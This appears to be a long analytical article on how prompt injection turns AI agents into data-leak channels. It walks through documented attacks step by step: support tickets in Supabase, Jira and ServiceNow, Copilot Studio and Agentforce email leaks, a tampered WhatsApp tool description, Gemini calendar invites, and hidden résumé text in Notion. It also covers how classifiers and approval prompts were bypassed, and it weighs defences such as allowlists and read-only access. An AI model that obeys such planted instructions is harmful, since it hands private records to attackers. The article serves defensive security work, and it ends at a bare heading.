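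Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity released a first fix two days later, but Chaikin and Sahib found it incomplete the next day. A test on 13 August suggested the flaw was fixed, and Brave published the details in a post on 20 August. Testing after publication showed that Perplexity had still not fully blocked this kind of attack, so Brave added a correction to the post and reported the problem to Perplexity again.

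## Support tickets as a two-way channel

In the attack on Comet, the login code appeared as a reply to the attacker's own comment. In Noma's test, the private file appeared under the issue that had carried the instructions. In both cases, the attacker could read the stolen data in the same public thread that carried the injection. Support tickets allow the same kind of attack, but only the attacker and the company can see the ticket.

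Almost anyone can open a support ticket. An employee reads it, sometimes with an AI agent's help, and both can usually see far more of the company's data than the person who opened the ticket. The reply goes back to that person, so an attacker can use one ticket both to give the agent instructions and to collect the result.

### How tickets differ from public pages

A stranger may notice and report a leak in a public comment, but only the attacker and the support staff can see a leak in a ticket, and the staff may have no reason to reopen the ticket. Researchers can look for suspicious comments in public repositories, as Microsoft did, but they can't search other companies' support tickets. The lack of reported thefts through tickets is therefore weak evidence that such thefts don't happen.

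The attacker can also continue the conversation. If the agent's first reply lists the tables in a database, the next message can ask for the contents of one of them. The company can delete a reply when it notices the leak, but many help desks also email each reply to the customer.

Blocking outside domains does not help, because the reply goes to the company's own help desk and the attacker reads it on the company's support site.

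*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a 2026 customer service case that worked differently. SalesBleed is a set of weaknesses in the agents that the software company Salesforce offers its customers. Planted instructions could make these agents leak customer records through DNS, the system that computers use to look up the network address of a domain name. A lookup reaches whoever runs the domain, so an attacker who owns a domain can read data that an agent adds to the domain name. A company can stop such a leak by restricting which domains its agents look up.

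### The Supabase demonstration

Supabase hosts Postgres databases for apps and websites. Its MCP connector lets coding agents inspect and query these databases. In mid-2025, the AI security company General Analysis used a test support desk, with the connector's default settings, to show how a customer's message could make a developer's agent hand over secret access tokens. Willison (2025) quotes the company's account in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, and Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* describes what each participant could do in the database.

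| Participant | What their database role allowed |
|---|---|
| Customer | Creating their own tickets and messages |
| Support worker | Reading and answering tickets, with no access to sensitive tables |
| Developer's agent | Reading and changing everything |

The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker, posing as a customer, sent a message addressed to the developer's agent. It asked the agent to read the private table of tokens and add its contents to the ticket as a new message.
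2. The developer asked Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to show the latest open ticket.
3. The agent looked up how the database was organised and fetched the ticket's messages, including the attacker's.
4. It ran one query that read every row of the token table and another that inserted the tokens into the ticket.
5. The attacker refreshed the ticket page and read them.

Supabase apps normally protect private data with row-level security, a feature of Postgres. Ordinary database permissions apply to whole tables, so a role can read either every message or none. Row-level security adds rules about individual rows. For example, a developer might write a rule that customers can see only the messages in their own tickets. Postgres then applies the rule to every query a customer makes, so a customer who asks for all messages gets only their own.

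The agent connected with a key for the role "service_role", which Postgres exempts from these rules because some of an app's own software needs access to all the data. Pomerium notes that Supabase's documentation warns developers never to expose such keys to customers. The agent didn't reveal the key, but it ran the customer's instructions with the key's access, which was just as useful to the attacker.

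Supabase later objected that its connector does not bypass row-level security, which stays "fully enforced", but acknowledged that the connector had run with higher privileges in this case. Postgres did follow its rules, but those rules exempt connections with such privileges, so they did not restrict the agent at all or protect the owner's tokens.

Like GitHub in the Pacman demonstration, Postgres could not detect that an outsider had prompted the query. The agent could not have read the tokens if it had handled the ticket under the customer's role or the support worker's role. The leak happened because a developer's agent, which had access to everything, read text that the company normally showed to people with much less access.

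Developers may often read tickets this way, because tickets contain bug reports. Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) describes another attack on Cursor, which Marina Simakov of the security company Zenity published that August. The planted text arrived through a connector to Jira, a program for tracking tasks and bugs.

### Supabase's response

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (16 September 2025) says its author first disputed the test's set-up because a professional security team would never have approved it. But many of Supabase's users build apps alone with AI, have no security team, and work directly on the database that holds their customers' data. The post accepts that the company has to help these users too.

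Supabase had already changed its connector to wrap the results of each query in a warning not to follow instructions found in the data. The company tested this on less capable models, which fall for injections more easily, to make sure they would resist the attack. It also experimented with using language models to detect dangerous content. The post concludes that these measures "reduced risk but did not eliminate it", and Supabase's documentation still calls the wrapping "not foolproof".

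Testing on weaker models is sensible because a stronger model will probably resist an attack that a weaker one resists, but it covers only the attacks Supabase tried. Supabase gives no success rates, so it is unclear how much the warning helps. In September 2025, the company said nobody had reported a customer losing data through the connector.

Its main advice is to keep agents away from live customer data and give them a development database with invented or anonymised records. This suits a developer building or testing an app, but a support desk's agent has to work with real tickets.

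### Read-only database access

Supabase recommends read-only mode for people who must connect an agent to real data. Willison points out that this removes one part of the lethal trifecta. In read-only mode, the agent could still have read the tokens but could not have added them to the ticket.

Read-only mode is needed because the connector uses a single tool to run all ordinary database queries. The agent reads tickets with this tool and can also use it to insert messages, so switching the tool off to block inserts would also stop the agent from reading tickets. In read-only mode, the connector runs every query as a Postgres user without permission to write, so the database rejects any insert, even if the model has been persuaded to attempt one. According to Supabase, the mode also disables the connector's other tools for making changes, such as those that create projects or deploy code.

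Supabase also recommends limiting the connector to a single project. That protects a user's other projects, but it would not have prevented this leak, because the tickets and the tokens were in the same database.

Supabase describes read-only mode as "recommended by default", but users have to turn it on by adding an option to the connector's web address. Supabase's set-up pages can add the option, but as of July 2026 the sample configuration in the connector's public instructions left it out. A developer who copies that sample gives the agent permission to write.

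Read-only access closes one route out of the database. If the same agent also has an email connector, an attacker can plant instructions for it to read the tokens from the database and email them. Supabase says prompt injection remains the number one concern in read-only mode.

The protection also depends on how well the software enforces it. Datadog Security Labs examined a Postgres connector that Anthropic published as a reference for other developers and has since archived. The connector was supposed to be read-only, but a flaw let it run arbitrary database commands.

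Another option is a narrower database role. Tansive's developer, who built a tool for filtering agents' database queries, acknowledges that Postgres roles could have handled the Supabase example. A suitable role might let the agent read and write support messages but not access the token table. The agent could then still answer customers, which it cannot do in read-only mode. But if the role allows access to every customer's messages, an attacker could have the agent copy other people's tickets instead of the tokens.

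### Jira Service Management

Jira Service Management is a help-desk product from the software company Atlassian. Customers submit requests through a web portal, and staff handle them in Jira. Atlassian released its own MCP connector in May 2025. A month later, three employees of the network security company Cato Networks showed that an outsider could use a ticket to obtain internal data through the connector (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025, *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*).

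In the demonstration, an outsider who never had access to the connector submitted a ticket containing instructions. A support engineer then used the connector with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model to process the ticket. The agent followed the instructions with the engineer's permissions, collecting internal data from the help desk and writing it into the ticket. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* describes the attacker as an anonymous user and notes that an automation could process the ticket instead of an engineer.

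The user is harder to blame here than in the Supabase case, because the engineer was reading tickets as part of normal support work. Giving the agent only the access that support staff have would have protected Supabase's tokens, but it offers less protection when the attacker wants something the staff can see.

The demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works. Waizel and colleagues don't report how many attempts they made. PromptRiskDB's *Living Off AI*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classifies the case as an exercise and links no CVE to it. The Cato researchers also used a Google search to find many companies with Atlassian support portals that attackers could target. The search shows where an outsider might submit a ticket, but not whether those companies process tickets with an agent.

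Waizel and colleagues recommend a rule that blocks, or raises an alert about, an agent's calls to tools that create, add or edit content. Cato sells a product that can apply such rules. Blocking these calls would have prevented the leak, but it would also have prevented legitimate replies and updates. A rule based on tools' names would have missed the Supabase attack, because that connector's query tool has the same name whether it reads or writes.

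In an undated notice to customers, Atlassian calls the use of agents with its products a "customer-elected action" and warns that AI models are highly susceptible to unexpected instructions. It suggests giving agents as little access as possible, keeping logs, and having a person approve any action that changes data. The notice does not mention Cato's demonstration.

### ServiceNow

ServiceNow makes software that large organisations use to run their internal help desks. Its Now Assist product includes agents that can pass work to one another. In 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni showed that an employee with few permissions could exploit this to read a ticket they were not allowed to see. The attacker is an insider, or someone who has taken over an employee's account.

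Costello gave an administrator two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents. One read tickets and sorted them into categories, and the other could read, create and update tickets and similar records. He then created an ordinary user who could submit tickets but not read anyone else's. This user submitted a ticket and, in its description, instructed any agent reading it to copy a restricted ticket's description into the submitted one, or to find another agent that could if it couldn't do so itself.

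When the administrator had the first agent process the ticket, that agent enlisted the second agent, which copied the restricted text into the ticket. The ordinary user owned the ticket, so they could open it and read the text. ServiceNow's own protection against prompt injection was enabled throughout.

An administrator might reasonably have thought the first agent harmless, since its job was to sort tickets. But it could reach the second agent's tools because of three default settings:

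- The language models that ServiceNow offers for these agents support searching for other agents.
- ServiceNow puts agents into the same team when an administrator makes them available in the same place, such as one chat assistant.
- ServiceNow makes each agent discoverable to the rest of its team when an administrator publishes it.

The agents also run by default with the permissions of whoever starts the task. Here that is the administrator, so the agents can read the restricted ticket. The default team and discovery settings are not enough for the attack, which also requires tools that run without supervision.

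ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reports that the company updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. Costello recommends that administrators require a user's approval for powerful tools and put agents in separate teams by task. With separate teams, the sorting agent could not have called the one that edits records. AppOmni sells a product that monitors these agents, but customers can make both changes without it.

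Costello also used the same weakness to get agents to email the contents of records out of a system that had outgoing mail enabled. He needed the round trip only to return data to a user through the ticket itself.

### Internal notes and public replies

Most help desks allow two kinds of comment on a ticket. A public reply goes to the customer, while an internal note is visible only to staff. Whether an agent has leaked data by writing in a ticket therefore depends on what it copied and which kind of comment it wrote.

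| What the agent copies | Where the agent writes it | Does the customer learn something private? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's own earlier message | Public reply | No |
| An internal note from the same ticket | Public reply | Yes |
| Another customer's ticket | Public reply | Yes |
| Another customer's ticket | Internal note | Not unless someone later shares the note |

Copying an internal note into a public reply is the hardest of these leaks to prevent by limiting access. The note might say that staff suspect the customer of fraud, or how large a refund they are willing to offer. An agent that reads the whole ticket before answering already has this information and doesn't need to open any other record. Limiting an agent to one ticket per session, like Invariant Labs' rule of one repository per session, would have stopped the copying in Costello's test, but it would not stop an agent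 from copying a note within the same ticket. None of the Supabase, Atlassian or ServiceNow demonstrations tested an agent on a ticket that held both internal and public comments.

The agent's software could remove internal notes before the model sees the ticket. That would protect them, but the agent would then answer without knowing what staff had found out. The software could instead let the agent read everything but write only internal notes, and have a staff member send the reply. This is a form of staged write, and it breaks the round trip as long as the staff member notices any private data before sending the reply.

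To enforce such a rule, a program has to recognise which kind of comment a tool call will create. This is easy if the connector has one tool for notes and another for replies. In the Supabase demonstration, the agent inserted a row into a table, and the support app showed that row to the customer. A program could not have told from the query alone whether the row was a note or a reply. In the ServiceNow test, the agent changed the ticket's description, which is neither, so a rule that covered only comments would not have blocked the change.

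Help-desk software can also give a model data that the software's user isn't allowed to read. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-31424* (April 2026) listed such a flaw in Zammad, an open-source help desk. One of Zammad's AI features added data to the model's prompt without properly checking the user's permissions. Zammad fixed the flaw in version 7.0.1. It was not a prompt injection, but a model that receives such data could repeat it in a draft reply even without an attacker.

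In some products, no human sends the reply. Adversa AI's *Zendesk AI Agent Security Risks* rates the agent in Zendesk, a widely used help desk, as having all three capabilities of the lethal trifecta by default. Customers' messages reach the model without any independently verified injection detection. The assessment also rates the possible damage as limited. It is based on the product's documented set-up, not on an observed attack.

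Restricting an agent to internal notes stops customers from reading what it writes, but employees still read it. Waizel and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack in which someone takes over a business partner's email account and submits a request through the partner's support portal. Instructions planted in the request make an agent add a comment to every open Jira issue that links to a fake internal page. An employee follows the link, and the page installs malware that steals their login details. An agent that could write only internal notes could still post that link.

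## Emails, chat messages and calendar invites

When an agent sends an email, it fills in the address itself, whereas the help desk determines who receives the answer to a support ticket. A chat message likewise needs a phone number or a channel, and a calendar invitation needs a guest list. These are addressed messages, meaning that their recipients are an argument of the tool call. If planted text can change that argument, the attacker can have the agent send them private data directly.

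The recipient's address is visible before the agent sends anything, so the obvious remedy is a list of allowed recipients. How well the list works depends on whom the agent normally writes to.

### How an attacker becomes a recipient

An email tool usually has separate To, CC and BCC fields, and the other recipients cannot see who is in the BCC field. Chat tools tend to have a single field for a person or a channel. An attacker can use these fields in several ways.

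| How the attacker gets the message | What the tool call contains | What a program would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| As a new recipient | The attacker's address or number | Whether the address is one the agent should write to |
| As an added copy recipient | The right recipient, plus the attacker in a copy field | Every address field, including blind copies |
| As the sender of the message the agent is answering | The address of the person who wrote in | Whether the text contains data that this person should not see |
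| As a member of a channel | The channel's name or identifier | The channel's current members |

If a hijacked agent replaces an email's recipient with the attacker, someone may notice because the right person never gets the message. Copying the attacker on the email avoids this, since the right person still receives it and answers as usual.

Of the emails a hijacked agent could send, a reply looks the most innocent. The planted text does not need to contain an address, because the reply goes to whoever sent the email that carried it. The support desk attack described earlier works the same way, but through a ticket.

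When an agent posts to a chat channel, the tool call identifies the channel but does not list its members, who may include a client or contractor invited months ago. A program has to query the chat service to find out who can read the post.

Sending data to an address that the attacker supplies has become a common goal in public tests of prompt injection, including LLMail-Inject and AgentDojo.

### Zenity's customer-service agent

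In October 2024, Microsoft published a video about an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents without programming. Customers write to a shared inbox, and each email starts the agent. It looks up the customer's earlier projects, picks a suitable consultant and emails them the request with some background. No employee takes part until the consultant reads the email.

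Zenity, the company whose researcher attacked Cursor through Jira, built a simplified copy of this agent. As Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes it, the copy had a file showing which employee looked after which account, a tool for reading customer records in Salesforce, and a tool for sending email. The attacker knew only the address of the inbox and proceeded by email:

1. The attacker asked for the names of the files the agent could consult, and the agent emailed them back.
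2. A similar email got the agent to list its tools.
3. The attacker asked for the contents of the file by name and received all of it.
4. The attacker told the agent to fetch customer records with the Salesforce tool and send them. The answer contained dozens of records, as many as fitted into one email.

The early emails gave the attacker the names needed for the later ones. The file in the test had only about ten rows, but Zenity Labs puts the limit at about a hundred rows per email. An attacker can send as many emails as they like.

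Zenity gives no success rate, and it attacked its own copy of McKinsey's agent, which may have lacked protections that the original had. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) is instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports and considers many of them overhyped, but calls Zenity's sobering for anyone planning to introduce such agents. Zenity published the report on 7 July 2025. A month later it presented the work at the Black Hat security conference, together with attacks on ChatGPT, Cursor and other products (Zenity Labs, 2025).

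Zenity had already reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft issued a fix on 24 April, rated the flaw critical and paid Zenity $8,000. The demonstration emails then stopped working. From its tests, Zenity concluded that Microsoft had mainly added a classifier, a program that tries to recognise malicious instructions and keep them from the agent. Zenity expects attackers to get past the classifier by rewording their emails.

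Zenity advises specifying exactly which senders can start an agent. That suits an agent that works for a few colleagues, but a customer-service inbox has to accept mail from people the company may not know yet. It is much easier to restrict who the agent in the test could write to, because its job was to write to the company's own staff and every leak went to an outside address.

### Leaks that began with a web form

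Seven months after Microsoft's fix, the security company Capsule found another way to make a Copilot Studio agent email customer data to a stranger. It called the flaw ShareLeak. An attacker typed instructions into the comment field of a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents and lists, and disguised them as rules from the agent's operator. Copilot Studio placed the comment next to the real rules without filtering it.

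The agent then looked up customer data in its connected SharePoint lists and emailed it to the attacker through Outlook. According to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), the data included names, addresses and phone numbers.

Two safeguards failed. diyhaven858's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026), which reposts an article from the news site VentureBeat, reports that Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious, but the email still went out. Data loss prevention (DLP), which scans outgoing content for sensitive data, was not triggered either, because the system treated the Outlook action as authorised.

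Capsule found the flaw on 24 November 2025. Microsoft confirmed it on 5 December, patched it on 15 January 2026 and gave it the number CVE-2026-21520. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates its severity 7.5 out of 10 and classifies it as a flaw in a hosted service, so customers had nothing to install. Capsule called it highly unusual for a company to assign a CVE to a prompt injection in an agent-building platform.

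In an entry dated 24 January, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of ShareLeak. But Capsule didn't publish the details until almost three months later, and before then a company would have had little reason to search its outgoing mail for such a leak.

The VentureBeat article describes a leak in Capsule's tests that went ahead although Microsoft's safeguards had flagged it, but it mentions no successful attack after 15 January. Some coverage still gives the impression that the patch failed. Claw Times, for example, writes that the patch did not fully prevent data from leaking.

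Capsule also found a similar flaw, PipeLeak, in Agentforce, Salesforce's system for building agents. An attacker put instructions in a company's public web form, where potential customers, known as leads, can leave their details. When an employee later asked the agent to review the new lead, the agent fetched the records of other leads and emailed them out. The employee saw no sign of this, and Capsule reached no limit on how many records the agent would send.

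Salesforce had dealt with ForcedLeak, an attack through the same kind of form, the year before. In that attack, the agent put sales leads' email addresses into the web address of an image (summarised in Willison, 2025, *ForcedLeak*). Salesforce responded by restricting which web addresses its agents could use. PipeLeak didn't need a web address, because the agent sent the data with its own email tool.

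Salesforce acknowledged the injection but called the leak "configuration-specific" and pointed to an optional setting that requires a person to approve the agent's actions. Naor Paz, Capsule's chief executive, objected that an agent whose every operation needs approval is not really an agent. Claw Times reports that Salesforce later fixed the specific scenario and turned on human confirmation by default for agents' email actions.

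That default may not cover every agent. Adversa AI's *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks* warns that customer-built actions can send email without confirmation unless someone turns confirmation on for each action. CISO Whisperer's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes both companies' flaws as fixed, which is true of the attacks Capsule demonstrated. A company with its own Agentforce actions would still need to check their confirmation settings.

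Capsule Security had a commercial interest in the findings because it sells a product that checks agents' tool calls before they run. It announced its public launch and $7 million in funding on 15 April, the same day it disclosed both flaws (Capsule Security, 2026). Microsoft's CVE and Salesforce's changes independently support the findings.

In December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with emails that contain injected instructions, without the victim clicking on anything.

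### A changed recipient on WhatsApp

The agents in the Copilot Studio tests sent emails that no employee had asked for. In an earlier attack on the messaging service WhatsApp, the agent changed the recipient and content of a message the user wanted to send.

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (April 2025) tested Cursor with a connector that lets an agent read and send WhatsApp messages. The user had also installed a second connector, controlled by the attacker, which offered a tool for fetching a fact of the day. The tool's description was harmless when the user approved it. The second time the connector started, it supplied a new description containing instructions for the agent, and the software did not tell the user about the change.

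The software shows a model the descriptions of all its available tools, so the instructions in the fact tool's description reached the model without the agent having to use the tool. The instructions were to replace the recipient of any outgoing WhatsApp message with the attacker's number, add the user's recent chats to the text, and not mention doing so. They also included a false technical reason for these changes.

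Cursor asked the user to confirm the message, but the confirmation window showed the recipient only as a phone number, which few people would recognise as wrong. The text appeared to be a one-word greeting because the stolen chats were further to the right, out of view unless the user scrolled sideways. Unlike the owner in the Pacman demonstration, a user who looked before approving could still miss the leak.

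WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. This gave no protection, because the attacker was the recipient.

Two days later, Beurer-Kellner and his co-author Marc Fischer added a version of the attack without the malicious connector. The attacker needed only the user's phone number to send them a WhatsApp message containing the instructions. The agent read the message when it listed the user's chats, and this time it leaked the user's contacts.

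This version was harder to get working. The original text failed, and the researchers had to rewrite it to look like part of the WhatsApp connector's output. They suggest that models may give less weight to tool results than to tool descriptions, partly because of how developers train them. That fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models infer a text's role largely from its style. Text that imitates the connector's output may work better than text that is plainly a stranger's message.

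### Posts in Slack

Slack's automatic link previews can carry data out of a company even when the agent posts in a private channel. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* demonstrates this with a Slack connector that Anthropic published but no longer maintains. In its walkthrough, the user asks Claude Desktop to analyse a document, and the data at risk is the latest message in a Slack channel.

Without previews, the leak would depend on who belongs to the channel. Suppose an agent posts weekly summaries in a channel that a company shares with a client. If planted text gets the agent to include another client's prices, the post still has its usual place, time and form. A rule that the agent may post only in that channel would not prevent this leak.

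### A calendar event with the day's meetings

Gemini, Google's AI assistant, can read a user's calendar to answer questions about their schedule. It reads each event's title, time, guests and description. Anyone who sends the user an invitation can write the description, so an outsider can give the assistant text to read without having access to the user's account.

In January 2026, the security company Miggo showed how an attacker could use this. Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) quotes Liad Eliyahu, Miggo's head of research, who traces the attack to Gemini's habit of automatically taking in event data in order to be helpful. It went as follows:

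1. The attacker sent the user an invitation with instructions in its description, written in ordinary language.
2. Nothing happened until the user asked Gemini a routine question, such as whether they were free on a certain day.
3. To answer, Gemini loaded the user's events, including the attacker's, and followed the instructions.
4. It summarised the user's meetings, including private ones, and wrote the summary into a new calendar event.
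5. It replied to the user, and the attacker could open the new event and read the summary.

TechRepublic's *Google Gemini Flaw Let Attackers Access Private Calendar Data* notes that the text did not look suspicious and that the user did not have to click on anything. The instructions had no effect until the user asked about their schedule, so SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* slightly overstates the case when it describes the attack as needing no user interaction. But people connect an assistant to a calendar mainly to ask about their schedule, so an attacker could expect the user to ask soon.

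Google Calendar's privacy settings had kept the private meetings from the attacker, but Gemini read them with the user's access and copied them into an event that different people could read. According to Dataconomy's *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (2026), participants can see such an event in many companies' set-ups. Google also used a separate model to detect malicious instructions, but it missed these. Each step on its own was something a user might well ask for, such as summarising a day's meetings or creating an event.

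SiliconANGLE reported on 19 January in *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) that Google had mitigated the flaw. In June, Harvey (2026) reported in *WhatsApp Messages on Android Expose New Gemini AI Security Risk* that SafeBreach Labs had also got Gemini on Android phones to leak data by hiding instructions in a WhatsApp notification.

The readers of a calendar event are harder to predict than those of an email, because many employees share their calendars with colleagues who may not be on the guest list. If an agent writes a summary into an event without guests, a colleague with access to that calendar may still be able to read it, even though the tool call contains no address.

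### Lists of allowed recipients

A recipient allowlist is a list of addresses an agent may message. A program outside the model checks each address in a tool call against the list and blocks the call if any address is missing from it. Planted text can cause the model to add a new recipient, but it can't change the result of the check, which depends only on the addresses. Copilot Studio could support such a check because it lets an outside security service approve or block a tool call before it runs. The VentureBeat article recommends that companies restrict email from their Copilot Studio agents to the organisation's own domains.

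The list has to cover every field that can add a reader. The program also needs to check the members of any group address, because an address on the company's own domain may forward to a mailing list with outside members.

The documented attacks differ in how much such a list would have helped.

| Attack | Whom the agent has reason to write to | Effect of a recipient list |
|---|---|---|
| Zenity's customer-service agent | The company's own staff | Stops the leak |
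| ShareLeak | Staff, or customers too, depending on the agent's job | Stops the leak if the agent writes only to staff |
| PipeLeak | Staff, and leads if the agent also answers them | Fails if the list includes every lead, because the attacker can become one by filling in the form |
| WhatsApp | People the user knows | Stops the leak, unless the list includes everyone who has ever sent the user a message |
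| Gemini calendar | Colleagues and outside guests | Stops an unlisted outsider from being added as a guest, but not a colleague who can already see the calendar |

A list of approved recipients is enough by itself only if everyone on it is allowed to see everything the agent can read. An agent that handles one team's files and writes only to that team meets this condition. Zenity's agent came close to meeting it, provided the company was willing to let its customer-service staff see the customer records.

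A list of approved recipients does not stop an agent from leaking one customer's data to another. Suppose a company has 500 customers and puts all their addresses on the list. Each customer may see their own records but not anyone else's. If one customer sends an email containing injected instructions and the agent replies with another customer's records, the program that checks the list lets the reply through because the recipient is on it. The same problem arises with vendors and guests. For example, a supplier should receive purchase orders but not a rival supplier's prices.

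Allowing whole domains makes this worse. A company whose customers use Gmail would have to allow every Gmail address, including any that an attacker creates. Allowing a business partner's domain lets the agent write to every mailbox there, even one that an attacker has taken over, as in the hypothetical attack that Waizel and colleagues described.

A shorter list of allowed recipients for each task helps. When an email starts a task, the program can let the agent reply only to the sender. This stops an attacker from having the data sent or copied to another address. But an attacker could still send the first email themselves and receive the data in the reply, as Zenity's attacker did. To prevent that leak, the company also has to limit what the agent can read during the task, for instance to the records of the customer who wrote.

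When a user starts the task, the program can take the recipient from the user's request. If the user asks the agent to greet a friend on WhatsApp, the program can look up the friend's number in the contact list and refuse to send to any other number. This would have stopped both of Invariant Labs' attacks, since each changed the recipient of a message the user wanted to send. The check is less useful when the user asks the agent to answer everyone who asked about an invoice, because the agent has to find the recipients in emails that an attacker may have written.

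An agent can leak data even by emailing its own user. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, May 2026) discusses a flaw in Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that could email its user without asking for approval. The emails could contain images from outside websites, which could leak data, as in EchoLeak, when the user opened the message. The leaked data could include links that let anyone download the user's files from OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, without a login. Checking the recipient's address would not have caught the leak, because the emails went only to the user, who was already allowed to read the data.

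## Shared pages, wikis and workspaces

An agent that adds a page to a team's wiki only has to specify where the page goes, so a program has no recipient address to check, as it would with an email. Who can read the page depends on settings that people chose earlier, often for some other purpose. Notion, Confluence (Atlassian's wiki software) and Google Docs all work this way.

### How a page gets its readers

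A new Notion subpage inherits the permissions of the page above it, according to the company's *Sharing & permissions settings*. A page at the top level of a teamspace, the part of a workspace that belongs to one team, gets that teamspace's default permissions. Some teamspaces include everyone in the workspace.

A page can also have readers from outside the company. An employee can invite a client or contractor to a page as a guest, and the guest can normally read whatever anyone later adds beneath it. An employee can open a page to anyone with its link. Notion warns that people without the link can sometimes reach such a page, for example when a more widely shared page mentions it.

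Publishing a page turns it into a public website. Notion also publishes all the page's subpages unless someone restricts them, and the site updates automatically when the page changes. An agent that edits a published page is therefore writing on the public web, even if its only tool is a page editor.

Confluence pages inherit viewing restrictions from the pages above them, but Atlassian's *Add or Remove Page Restrictions* explains that they don't inherit editing restrictions. However, anyone on the internet who has a page's public link can read the page, whatever restrictions apply to it or to the pages above it (Atlassian's *How secure are public links?*). So restricting a section of the wiki after a leak doesn't turn off the public links inside it. Each page only ever has one public link, and turning it off and later on again restores access for everyone who kept the old address.

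On paid plans, Confluence sites created since 16 October 2023 allow public links by default, but each link stays off until someone who can edit the page turns it on. Atlassian says it keeps these links out of search engines, but pages that a company opens to anonymous users appear in Google searches, according to Atlassian's *Control whether spaces can turn on anonymous access*.

Files in Google Drive, including Google Docs, inherit access from their folder. Google no longer lets people give someone less access to a file than that person has to its folder, so a document that some of the folder's readers shouldn't see has to go in a subfolder with limited access. But an employee can open a single file to anyone with the link, and the folder's settings won't prevent it.

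Some edits change who can read a page. On Notion's more expensive plans, a database can have a rule that lets anyone named in a task's "assignee" field open that task. An agent that fills in the field then gives that person access, although the tool call looks like routine task management.

### An internal page with an outside reader

Suppose a company has a Notion page for an office move. It has invited a contractor to the page as a guest, with permission to edit, so that she can keep the schedule up to date. The contractor wants to know what rival firms have quoted for the next job, so she adds instructions to the schedule in a place where few people would look. An employee later asks an agent to tidy up the office-move pages, and the agent takes these steps:

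1. It reads the schedule, including the contractor's instructions.
2. It finds the rival quotes on a finance page that the employee can open and the contractor can't.
3. It creates a subpage called "Background" under the office-move page and copies the quotes into it.

The contractor can open "Background" because it has the same readers as the page above it. But the last tool call doesn't mention the contractor, and the page looks to the employee like any other internal page.

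The employee might notice the quotes and drag the office-move page into their private section. Notion then removes everyone else's access to that page but doesn't change the permissions of its subpages, so the contractor may still be able to read "Background".

Deleting the quotes from the subpage is not enough either. Notion's *Delete & restore content* explains that Notion saves a version of a page every ten minutes while someone is editing it, and another two minutes after the last edit. Anyone who can edit the page can open these versions. The contractor can edit the subpage, so she can still read the quotes after the employee deletes them. A guest who could only view the page would lose access to the deleted text, unless they had already copied it.

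Notion keeps old versions for 7 days on its free plan, 30 or 90 days on its middle plans, and as long as the customer likes on its Enterprise plan. During that time, people who gain editing rights after the deletion can also see the history. If the employee deletes the whole page, it stays in the trash for 30 days by default and becomes inaccessible to everyone, including the workspace's owners, after another 30 days.

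In Google Docs, too, only people who can edit a file can see its history. They can also copy an old version into a new file, as Google's *Find what's changed in a file* describes. Anyone with access to the copy can then read text that was deleted from the original. The file's owner can permanently erase old versions, except those that someone has named. In Confluence, space administrators can delete a single version. Atlassian's *Delete or Restore a Page* notes that the remaining versions keep their numbers, so other users can tell that one is missing.

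Before erasing the history, someone should save a copy in a restricted place, because it may be the company's best record of what the agent wrote and when.

### A résumé that leaked a hiring tracker

The contractor in the example needed access to a page. In January 2026, PromptArmor showed that an attacker with no access to a Notion workspace could still use an edit to steal data from it. The test, described in PromptArmor's *Notion AI*, used the assistant built into Notion, which can edit pages as well as answer questions about them. It went as follows:

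1. A user uploaded a candidate's résumé. It contained instructions in tiny white letters on a white background, with a white image on top.
2. The user asked Notion AI to update the notes on the candidate in a hiring tracker.
3. The agent collected all the text in the tracker and added it to the end of a web address on the attacker's server. It then inserted an image with that address into the page.
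4. Notion saved the edit, and the user's browser requested the image from the attacker's server.
5. Notion asked the user whether they trusted the outside site.

By the time the user was asked to approve the edit, the attacker could already read the tracker's text in the server's logs, so refusing the edit did not prevent the leak. The text included candidates' salary expectations, feedback on the candidates and the company's diversity hiring goals.

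Notion uses a language model to scan uploaded files for malicious instructions. PromptArmor did not focus on bypassing this scan, because an attacker could plant the same text in a web page or a Notion page, which Notion doesn't appear to scan. The test therefore shows how data could leave once the agent was hijacked, but not how often an attacker would succeed in hijacking it.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 December 2025 through HackerOne, a platform that receives and sorts bug reports for other companies. Five days later, PromptArmor learned that the report had been closed as "Not Applicable". It published its findings on 7 January. Notion contacted PromptArmor the same day and had a fix running that night. According to PromptArmor's later update, HackerOne's staff seem to have handled the report before it reached Notion, so Notion's security team probably never rejected it.

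PromptArmor found a related weakness in Notion Mail's drafting assistant. If a user asked it to write an email based on an untrusted page, it could put an image in the draft that leaked the user's request or the contents of other pages the user had mentioned. This could happen even if the user never sent the email. The fix that Notion confirmed to PromptArmor covers document edits, and PromptArmor doesn't mention one for email drafts.

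### Between writing and fetching

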